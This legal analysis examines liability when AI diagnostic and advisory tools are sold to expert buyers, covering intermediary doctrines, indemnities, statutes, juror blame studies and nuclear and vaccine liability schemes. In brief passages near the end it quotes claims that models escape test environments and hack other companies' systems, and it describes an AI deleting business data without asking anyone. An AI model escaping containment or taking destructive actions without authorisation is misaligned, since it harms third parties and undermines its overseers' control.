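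In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician named William Johnson sued an equipment manufacturer for not warning him that heating pipes containing a common refrigerant can produce phosgene, a poisonous gas. Johnson said the gas had scarred his lungs. He had completed a year-long course and held the highest federal certification for the work, but he said he had never heard of phosgene. The California Supreme Court ruled against him under the sophisticated-user defence. Under this defence, a manufacturer need not warn trained people about a danger that they knew or should have known about. What they should have known depends on what is generally known in the trade, even if a particular technician does not know it. The court thought that a manufacturer could not find out which technicians had forgotten their training, and that warning experts about familiar dangers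 would lead people to ignore warnings.

Johnson's training counted against his own claim, but the scan patient has no training, and the radiologist, who does, has not been hurt. A vendor that wants to rely on someone else's expertise therefore needs another rule. The California Supreme Court, which also decided Johnson's case, adopted one in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb handled cement pipe containing asbestos while working in a warehouse in the 1970s, and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Few companies knew more about asbestos than Johns-Manville, which had been aware of its health hazards since the 1930s. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn such a customer.

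Under the rule in *Webb*, known as the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, a supplier must prove two things. The first is that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. The second is that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would come into contact with the product. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly.

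The court described a case in which a supplier met this standard. A manufacturer of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings did not work with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The manufacturer had no practical way to reach each skier, and the shop had its own legal duty to its customers. An appeal court held that the manufacturer had done enough.

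Special Electric did not qualify for the sophisticated intermediary defense. Mondaq's *California Supreme Court adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine for products liability claims* explains that the evidence conflicted on whether Johns-Manville knew about the dangers of crocidolite, as opposed to asbestos in general. There was no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. According to the American Law Institute's *California adopts Restatements sophisticated intermediary doctrine*, the court added that a jury could have found any such reliance unreasonable. The jury's verdict, which put 18% of the fault on Special Electric and 49% on Johns-Manville, therefore stood.

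The hospital's letter helps the vendor more here than in most of its other arguments. Special Electric had no evidence of reliance, while the vendor has a signed promise that a radiologist will review every scan. The letter proves that the vendor relied on the hospital, but not that this reliance was reasonable. The California Supreme Court said that a supplier cannot ignore known facts indicating a substantial risk that the buyer will fail to warn. A staffing plan with a quarter of the necessary hours is such a fact.

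Unlike a bulk supplier of raw materials, the vendor also can't easily claim that it had no way to warn the patient. Its software drafts the report, so the vendor could include a warning that AI prepared the draft and may miss some tumours. The patient might then ask for a second reading.

### Four conditions for relying on an expert buyer

These decisions suggest four conditions under which a vendor can reasonably rely on an expert buyer to manage a danger. No court has adopted them as a single test. The table applies them to the hospital and to a company that runs X-ray vans for factories. The technicians in the vans take images but are not trained to read them, and the company promises that "a member of staff" will check each report.

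| Condition | Where it comes from | The hospital | The X-ray vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows the specific failure | *Webb*, where knowing about asbestos in general might not have been enough | Yes, once the radiologists have the test results | The technicians can read the results but not use them |
| The buyer can detect the failure in a given case | *Cornish*, where a doctor could watch for early symptoms | Often, because the radiologist has the image | No |
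| The buyer judges each case independently | *Reyes*, where nobody weighed the vaccine for the child | Only with enough time and a reading made before seeing the draft | No |
| The buyer has the power to decline | The Restatement's requirement that the provider can reduce the risk | Yes for a single draft, less clearly for the whole system | Little, since nobody there can replace the model |

The hospital's weakest point is independent judgment, because even experienced readers catch fewer of an AI's misses after seeing its output. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight of medical AI requires competence and independence from the system's conclusions, not just a human in the process. *Reyes* supports the same view, since the nurse's presence did not protect Wyeth from liability.

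It is easy to overlook whether the buyer can decline to use the model. A radiologist may be free to reject any draft, but a hospital that has cut its staff because of the model might be unable to switch it off. If the vendor later warned the hospital of a serious fault, managers would have to choose between a faulty model and a backlog of unread scans. Before the sale, the vendor could ask how the hospital would read its scans during a month without the model.

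The X-ray vans fail nearly every condition, and a longer warning would not help, because a technician who knows that the model misses tumours behind the heart still cannot see them. The company could hire an outside radiologist to read every image, and the vendor would then apply the four conditions to that radiologist. Otherwise the vendor should treat the model as working alone, and sell it only with evidence that it is ready to do so. Warning each factory worker that a clear result does not rule out cancer might satisfy the duty to warn, but the model would still miss the tumours.

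### AI behind the clinician and AI advising patients

Legal scholars have begun to apply the doctrine to AI. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that when AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, the doctrine may still protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn patients. When AI advises patients directly, there is no clinician in between, so the reason for this protection disappears. They think the developer's exposure to liability is real and growing, although courts have yet to settle which legal theory applies.

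In a study published in 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, which lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Newer models may well get this right. But if a hospital's software made the same mistake, a prescriber would probably recognise it, whereas a patient at home might take both pills. In a US survey of 2,406 adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of what it told them.

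A chatbot company might try to make doctors its intermediaries by telling users to consult them. Etkin and Joralemon argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients about advice from chatbots, which would make such a warning a little more effective. The company still could not rely on it, because many patients may not tell their doctors. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. Doctors cannot correct a chatbot's answer if they don't know the patient asked for one, and the company has usually told them nothing about its model's failures.

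Few courts have ruled on AI whose output clinicians review. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a negligence case about software for preventing heart disease. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. This is one of the vendor's best precedents, because a licence limited what the developer owed to someone who was not a party to it. The scan vendor might find it hard to use, though, since its own model interprets the scan and drafts the finding. *Sampson* also does not decide what a developer owes when it knows that the clinic's review is failing.

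Some defence lawyers expect AI to strengthen the doctrine. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) suggests that if courts trust doctors because doctors know more than patients, they should trust doctors with AI even more. The argument is about drug makers, who would benefit from better-informed prescribers. It helps the AI's supplier less, because a doctor who believes the AI's wrong answer about a drug such as verapamil is a worse intermediary than a doctor who didn't consult it.

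### Whether clinicians can check opaque or invented output

Critics argue that the doctrine should not protect AI developers at all, because clinicians cannot judge the systems' output. Xu makes this case with an imaginary patient who needs the blood thinner apixaban. The prescribing information calls for half the usual dose for anyone who meets two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more (a sign of poor kidney function). The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a level of 1.7, so he meets all three. A language model reads these numbers correctly but recommends the full dose and cites a guideline that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the recommendation, and the patient bleeds severely.

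The doctrine presumes that the doctor can judge the risk to a particular patient better than the manufacturer can. Xu argues that the reverse is true when an AI system invents evidence and presents it fluently, because the developer is better able to detect such failures than a doctor in a busy clinic. Xu would therefore make developers more liable the further their systems operate from meaningful human review, however regulators classify those systems.

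Defenders can reply that doctors have never needed to understand how everything they use works. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, reports the argument that human reasoning is also a black box, since people can give reasons for a conclusion but cannot explain the complex process that produced it. Psychiatrists have also prescribed lithium for decades although nobody fully understands how it steadies mood, and courts do not treat them as incapable of judging its risks.

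The reply succeeds against the complaint that AI is opaque. A psychiatrist can prescribe lithium safely without knowing how it works, because trials have shown how often it helps and what dose is toxic, and a blood test shows how much is in the patient's blood. A doctor could rely on an opaque model in the same way if there were good trials of it and some way to check each answer.

The argument is less convincing when the model invents evidence, because the doctor may have no equivalent of the blood test, or no time to use it. Xu's example falls in between. The three criteria are in the drug's prescribing information, so a doctor who looked them up would find the mistake within a minute or two. The invented guideline is dangerous because it makes looking them up seem unnecessary. A vendor could reduce that danger by having the software display the official criteria next to the patient's age,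 weight and creatinine level, taken directly from the label and the medical record instead of from the model's text. A warning that the model "may produce errors" does not, by itself, give doctors a quick way to tell which answers are wrong.

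## Writing the contract and dividing the fault

If the sale goes ahead, lawyers for the vendor and the hospital have to turn the hospital's letter into a contract. The phrase "takes full responsibility" does not specify an amount, a standard of review or the claims it covers, and the two sides would probably read it differently after an injury.

### Clauses that carry the buyer's promise

A use restriction limits what the buyer may do with the system. Large AI developers put theirs in usage policies that apply to customers generally. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and the areas it lists include medicine, employment and insurance. Google's policy has a similar ban on automated decisions "without human supervision". Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires that in high-risk fields "a qualified professional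 in that field must review the content or decision" before it is final. This rule covers outputs that reach consumers, so software that drafts text for a hospital's own staff may fall outside it.

These policies make human review a condition of use, but the quoted phrases set no standard for its quality. A radiologist who approves a draft after four seconds still counts as a qualified professional who has reviewed it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 statute on automated decisions, has a stricter definition that contract drafters elsewhere could borrow. A "meaningful" reviewer has training and the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The scan contract could add numbers, such as minimum staffing hours and a catch rate of 80% on planted errors. The hospital would then know what it had to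 pay for, and a court could tell whether the hospital had kept its promise.

A vendor that keeps supplying and billing after it learns that the buyer has broken a review clause can lose its rights over the breach, because courts may treat the vendor as having accepted it.

A warranty disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the sale. Under American sales law, a seller impliedly promises that the goods suit the buyer's particular purpose if it knows that purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on its expertise. The scan vendor knows what the hospital wants to do, so it would want a clear written disclaimer. A general disclaimer usually does not cancel a specific factual claim. If the vendor promised in its brochure that the model finds 99% of early tumours, the hospital could still hold the vendor to that figure.

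A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year, that is the most it could recover from the vendor, even after paying a patient millions. If the cap applies to both companies and the contract doesn't exempt the indemnity, the hospital's promise to cover any claim would also be limited to $200,000.

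The indemnity also has to cover the vendor's own mistakes, which are mainly what the vendor wants protection from. Courts read such promises narrowly. Since *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), Texas courts have enforced an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly says it covers that negligence. The hospital's letter promises only to "cover any claim", so it would probably fail that test.

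### Dividing a $10 million award

Suppose a jury awards the patient $10 million and finds the vendor 30% at fault and the hospital 70%. A properly worded clause in the contract requires the hospital to indemnify the vendor in full, with no cap. But the hospital can pay only $4 million, including its insurance.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from either company. If she collects it from the vendor, the vendor claims $10 million from the hospital and recovers $4 million. If she takes the hospital's $4 million first, the vendor pays the remaining $6 million. In both cases the vendor ends up paying $6 million, twice its share of the fault.

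The indemnity doesn't change that result. Without it, a defendant that has paid more than its share can generally claim the excess from the other defendants, so the vendor could still have claimed $7 million from the hospital and would have recovered the same $4 million. The indemnity gets the vendor more money only if the hospital can pay more than its own $7 million share.

| What the hospital can pay | Vendor's final cost without an indemnity | Vendor's final cost with a full indemnity |
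|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| $7 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $9 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $3 million | Nothing |

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The vendor owes $3 million, and the hospital owes $7 million but can pay only $4 million. The patient therefore receives $7 million of the $10 million owed.

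The indemnity can then make the patient worse off. It lets the vendor claim its $3 million back from the hospital, so the vendor and the patient compete for the same $4 million. If their claims rank equally, each receives 40 cents on the dollar. The vendor recovers $1.2 million, and the patient's total falls to $5.8 million.

American states have adopted both rules and several compromises, which are summarised in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). One common compromise limits joint and several liability to defendants whose fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. In such a state, the vendor would owe only $3 million for its 30% of the fault. Some states also redistribute what a bankrupt defendant cannot pay, usually in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. If the patient had been 10% at fault, the vendor 30% and the hospital 60%, the hospital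 would leave $2 million of its share unpaid. The vendor would bear $1.5 million of that and the patient $500,000.

A hospital that has lost a few large malpractice cases may have no money left to pay an indemnity, unlike a government, which can pay out of taxes. A vendor should therefore ask for security that would still pay out if the hospital went bankrupt, such as a bank's letter of credit.

### Clauses that courts refuse to enforce

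None of these clauses binds the patient, and the EU's new product liability directive expressly bars a vendor from using a contract to limit its liability to her. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses even between the companies that signed them.

Gross negligence is a common ground for refusing to enforce a liability cap. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company monitored the fire alarms of a Manhattan skyscraper under a contract that excluded or capped its liability. Its dispatcher ignored several alarm signals during a fire, believing the system was out of service. New York's highest court held that the contract could not protect the company if the company had shown reckless indifference to the rights of others, and left that question for trial. A scan vendor that received logs of four-second approvals every month and did nothing would face a similar accusation and could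 lose its cap.

In New York, an indemnity is harder to defeat than a cap on liability. In *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), the state's Court of Appeals held that public policy forbids an indemnity only to the extent that it covers intentional harm. The difference makes sense because a cap can leave the injured party without compensation, whereas an indemnity mainly changes who pays.

Courts usually assume that companies can protect their own interests when they sign a contract, but not always. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not keep up with the harvest. The seller's printed form disclaimed all warranties and excluded compensation for consequential losses. An appeal court refused to enforce these terms, partly because the farm had no real chance to negotiate and the seller was better placed to know whether the machine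 could do the job. A small clinic that accepted a vendor's standard terms could make the same argument, but it would be much harder for a hospital group whose managers wrote the letter themselves to persuade the vendor to sell.

### Insurers that exclude AI losses

A hospital's ability to pay depends heavily on its insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

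Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions apply to systems that create content such as text or images. Software that drafts a chest X-ray report seems to qualify, while older software that only marks suspicious areas might not. Because the exclusions are optional, a vendor has to read the buyer's own policy to find out whether it contains them.

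It should start with the hospital's malpractice policy, since that insurer would normally handle the patient's claim. Professional liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract, and they did so long before AI. In the $10 million example, even if the policy limit were high enough to cover the whole award, the insurer might pay the hospital's own $7 million and refuse the $3 million the hospital had promised to pay for the vendor.

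Other insurers see AI losses as a business opportunity, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from underperforming AI through a company called Armilla. An insurer selling such cover has its own reasons to test the system. If it refuses to cover a scan reader or charges a very high premium, the vendor should take that as evidence that the model may not be ready.

### How Colorado divides fault

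Colorado's 2026 statute sets out how vendors and buyers share liability. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law. Its liability rule applies only to claims under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions, such as those about hiring, lending or housing, so it would not cover an ordinary claim over a missed tumour.

Suppose instead that an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The employer promises to have managers review every rejection and to reimburse the vendor for any damages. The tool ranks older applicants lower because of their age, the managers reject them, and the applicants sue.

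Under the statute, a court assigns the vendor and the employer each a share of the fault. The statute creates no new joint and several liability, so a vendor that is 30% at fault should owe 30% of the damages unless existing law makes it liable for more. The employer's promise to reimburse that 30% is "contrary to public policy and void". Neither company can use an indemnity to pass on damages for its own acts or omissions, but the vendor can still buy insurance against those damages.

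As an exception, the vendor is not liable if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. An indemnity covering such a use is also valid if the vendor gave the employer the documents the statute requires. These include the tool's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review.

This exception could lead to disputes when a buyer has promised human review. If the contract permits the tool only with a manager's review, and the managers approve rejections without reading them, the vendor will argue that it never contracted for that use. The applicants may reply that the vendor configured the software to let a manager reject 50 people with one click. I think the applicants have the better argument, because under the statute the vendor can be liable for uses it either configured or contracted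 for. No court has decided the point yet.

A reasonable argument against banning indemnities is that the employer controls its managers' time and training, and an indemnity gives it a stronger reason to spend money on both. But a fully effective indemnity weakens the vendor's reason to fix the tool. Colorado's approach makes each company pay for its own share of the fault, which should work well if courts can estimate the shares reasonably accurately.

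*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) also calls for lawmakers to allocate liability between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. It distinguishes data changes that someone makes strategically from those that occur independently as the world changes. A contract can divide risks by source too. The hospital could take responsibility for misses caused by new scanners that it did not tell the vendor about, and the vendor for misses caused by retraining the model.

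### Proposals in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A developer could be liable for a defective system even if someone misused it, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

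Under this bill the hospital would often be dismissed from the patient's federal claim. A buyer would ordinarily be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the buyer on request, if the developer was part of the case and able to pay. Careless review is not a modification and would rarely be intentional misuse. The patient could probably still sue the hospital for malpractice under state law.

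If the vendor were insolvent, the hospital might have to pay in its place and could then seek reimbursement from the vendor, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the hospital's letter.

The bill would also make a term in a developer's contract with a buyer unenforceable if it "unreasonably limits liability". A very low cap on liability could fail that test. An indemnity might survive, since the vendor would remain fully liable to the patient and the contract would only change who paid in the end. If both companies were at fault, each could be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm it caused. That wording mixes two rules, so a court would have to decide whether the vendor in the earlier example owed $3 million or $10 million.

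The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

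In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The proposed liability rule seems to fit incidents like these. A draft report that misses a tumour is less clearly an action against a third party, so the scan vendor's liability under the rule would depend on the final wording.

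Other proposals would increase vendors' exposure. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for injured outsiders to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted two model bills for states. The first, described in its *product liability model bill one pager* (2026), would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. A frontier developer is one that builds the most advanced models. The second, described in its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), has a similar ban on forcing others to indemnify such a developer.

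The institute presents the ban on shifting liability as protection for small and medium-sized businesses against predatory contracts. That reason is good for a clinic that has to accept a large developer's standard terms, but weaker for a large hospital group that offered the indemnity itself. Even then, the ban would preserve the developer's incentive to make its model safer.

### Where jurors put the blame

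Under most of these rules, what each company pays depends on the percentages of fault that a judge or jury assigns. American law does not let jurors assign a percentage to the AI system, even if they want to, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages.

To see where that blame would go, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

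Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one story. One participant gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

Three participants first gave the same answer about the leaked manuscript, then changed it in different ways once they could no longer blame the AI.

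| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant who moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant who scaled up every share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant who moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the award were $10 million and the court deducted the victim's share, the last participant's change would cost the victim $1.5 million.

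In the experiment, participants blamed the AI system in 97 usable answers. In 71 of these (73%), the victim or the user took on some of the AI system's share of the blame after the researchers removed that share. The proportion falls to 27% if scaling up every remaining share does not count as shifting blame to them. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because scaling up is a neutral way to reassign the missing share. American courts usually treat a bankrupt defendant's share in much the same way.

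Even the lower figure may overstate the bias. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people's answers change just from answering twice. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test disputes between a developer and a deployer, which they treated as mainly a matter for contract law because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Their results therefore can't show how a jury would divide fault between the scan vendor and the hospital. They are more relevant to the radiologist, who corresponds to the user in the experiment.

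The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the radiologist's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can take the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it, which protects the technology. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues see a resemblance to their own findings, although in 40 of the 97 answers some of the blame also moved to the victim, who was not an operator.

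A contract can set up a moral crumple zone. For example, the vendor requires review by a qualified professional, and the hospital assigns a radiologist but budgets only 30 seconds per scan. After a missed tumour, the vendor can point to the review clause and the hospital to the radiologist's approval. The hospital or its insurer will usually pay the damages, but the radiologist may face a complaint to the licensing board. A clause requiring the hospital to provide enough time and staff would at least give the radiologist written evidence of what the hospital had failed to do.

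Nguyen and colleagues instead suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had moved much of its blame to a user with little money. Jurors who knew about the rule might invent fault to make the richer defendant pay, though the experiment's final stage found little sign of this. After the researchers explained a rule with a threshold for full liability, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) moved across the threshold, as did 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. One participant did raise the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the story.

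With the remedy, the patient in the $10 million example would receive the full award. The vendor would pay $6 million of it, including $3 million of the hospital's share. The remedy would not help when jurors move blame to the victim, because the victim's own share still reduces the award.

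## When the law moves liability to the buyer or the state

Lawmakers and courts can end an injured person's claim against the manufacturer, which the hospital's letter cannot do. They have done so for nuclear equipment, vaccines and military hardware. In each case the buyer or the government had to do much more than promise to take responsibility.

### One payer for a nuclear accident

Suppose a faulty valve at a nuclear power plant lets radioactive steam escape and harms the neighbours. Under ordinary law they could sue the valve's manufacturer as well as the plant. Under the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty among mostly western European countries, they can claim only from the plant's operator. Lawyers call this liability channelling. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has a similar rule for many other countries.

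The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives two main reasons for letting victims sue only the operator. If they could also sue suppliers, every supplier would have to insure against the same accident, and nuclear insurance is limited. Victims would also have to wait through long lawsuits over who was at fault. After paying victims, the operator can recover the money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who intended to cause the damage.

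In return, the operator is liable even if it did nothing wrong, and it must carry insurance or other financial security. Since 2022, when a revision of the treaty took effect, the minimum liability has generally been €700 million. The state designates the operator, normally the plant's licence holder, so a company cannot make itself the only defendant by volunteering.

The treaty also leaves out risks that ordinary insurers can handle. Radioisotopes ready for medical use, for example, fall under ordinary law once they leave the nuclear installation, because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A missed tumour is a similar risk. It can kill the patient, but malpractice insurers pay for such errors every year.

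The United States achieves much the same result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the neighbours can still sue the valve maker, but the plant's insurance covers the valve maker too. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because the law directs the cost to the plant without barring claims against anyone else.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance, these payments and a 5% surcharge make about $16.3 billion available for one accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

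The scheme has never faced a very large accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a liability limit of about $48 billion, which would leave more than $42 billion to Congress. Money below the limit could also arrive slowly, because owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor and collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

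Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it pays victims more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. The shared layer of insurance gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants. When one utility's top executives ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the board and the regulator, which led to the executives being fired. But the industry founded the institute after Three Mile Island, so fear of another accident may explain its influence just as well as shared liability does.

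American suppliers still have duties to the regulator. A company that sells safety-related reactor parts must report any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

India's parliament chose a different rule in 2010, with the Bhopal disaster in mind. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary had killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Union Carbide was an American company. Under the 2010 law, a nuclear operator still had to pay the victims, but could then recover the money from a supplier that had provided defective equipment or substandard services. In the valve example, the plant would pay the neighbours and could then recover the money from the valve maker.

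Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes this exposure as open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. In December 2025, parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which lets an operator recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or someone meant to cause the harm. The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* points out that the BJP, whose government introduced the change, opposed weakening the supplier clause while in opposition in 2010.

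In exchange, operators of the largest plants face a higher liability cap of 30 billion rupees (about $330 million) instead of 15 billion. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm, explains that the central government covers damage above the operator's cap, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or roughly $400 million. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objects that the Act also bars civil courts from hearing matters it assigns to official bodies, which would prevent victims from suing operators in tort.

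Rathore (2026) argues in *Shared Liability* that the old clause gave suppliers a critical incentive to build safely. That is plausible but hard to test, because a supplier that stays out of a country builds nothing there. CSIS's *Back in Play* predicts that the new law will let American companies compete for Indian reactor contracts.

Channelling usually gives victims a single company to claim from and also protects the supplier, but India's first law left out the supplier's protection. A legislature could do the same for medical AI by requiring the hospital to pay the patient promptly and then letting it recover the money from the vendor if the model was defective. Under the indemnity the hospital offered, the hospital would instead cover the vendor's liability.

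### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus that seemed identical to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The federal government decided to vaccinate nearly the whole population before winter. Officials assumed that manufacturers would gladly supply the vaccine at close to cost, although Bruce Dull of the federal Center for Disease Control had already warned in a memo of 5 January that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978).

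The makers refused to go ahead without legal protection. After the *Reyes* polio vaccine case, they feared having to pay for almost any injury that followed a vaccination. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) reports that they could not find insurance at an acceptable price and would not carry the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety testing. Much like the scan vendor, they had a product whose risks they had not had time to measure and a buyer who wanted it at once.

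In August 1976 Congress required anyone injured by the swine flu vaccine through a mistake by a maker, clinic or health worker in the programme to claim against the United States alone. The liability rules stayed largely the same. The government could then recover what it paid from a participant that had been negligent or had broken its contract.

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials stopped them in mid-December after finding a strong statistical link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in *Gaul v. United States* (1984). By then, more than 45 million people had received the vaccine, and the feared pandemic never came. The first estimate was one case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 cases. A later study put the rate at half that.

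By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of about $3.16 billion. The government had paid $36,600 on 11 of them, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, a report by Congress's auditors. In June 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had announced that most people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would no longer have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. The government accepted that the vaccine was the cause if the disease began within ten weeks of the injection. By December 1983 it had paid more than $73 million, or about $1.60 for each person vaccinated.

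The makers still had a reason to manufacture the vaccine carefully, since the government could sue them for negligence. They also had $230 million of liability insurance, and GAO thought the government might recover some of its costs from them. But a side effect that nobody could have expected would not by itself have made a maker negligent, so the Act protected the makers most against unknown dangers. A similar statute for medical AI would help the scan vendor less, because the government could argue that the vendor was negligent in selling a model it knew missed tumours.

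Under a stricter 2005 statute, Americans hurt by a vaccine in a declared health emergency generally cannot sue the maker unless it committed wilful misconduct, and they apply to a federal fund instead. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that the fund had paid 51 of the 92 claims it had found eligible, a total of nearly $6.5 million. The 1976 programme paid more than eleven times as much after a ten-week campaign. An injured person's position therefore depends heavily on the terms of the scheme that replaces lawsuits.

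### Boyle and the helicopter hatch

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in April 1983 but could not get out of the aircraft and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) created a defence for manufacturers in this position. Writing for five of the nine justices, Scalia held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

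1. The United States approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the equipment.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

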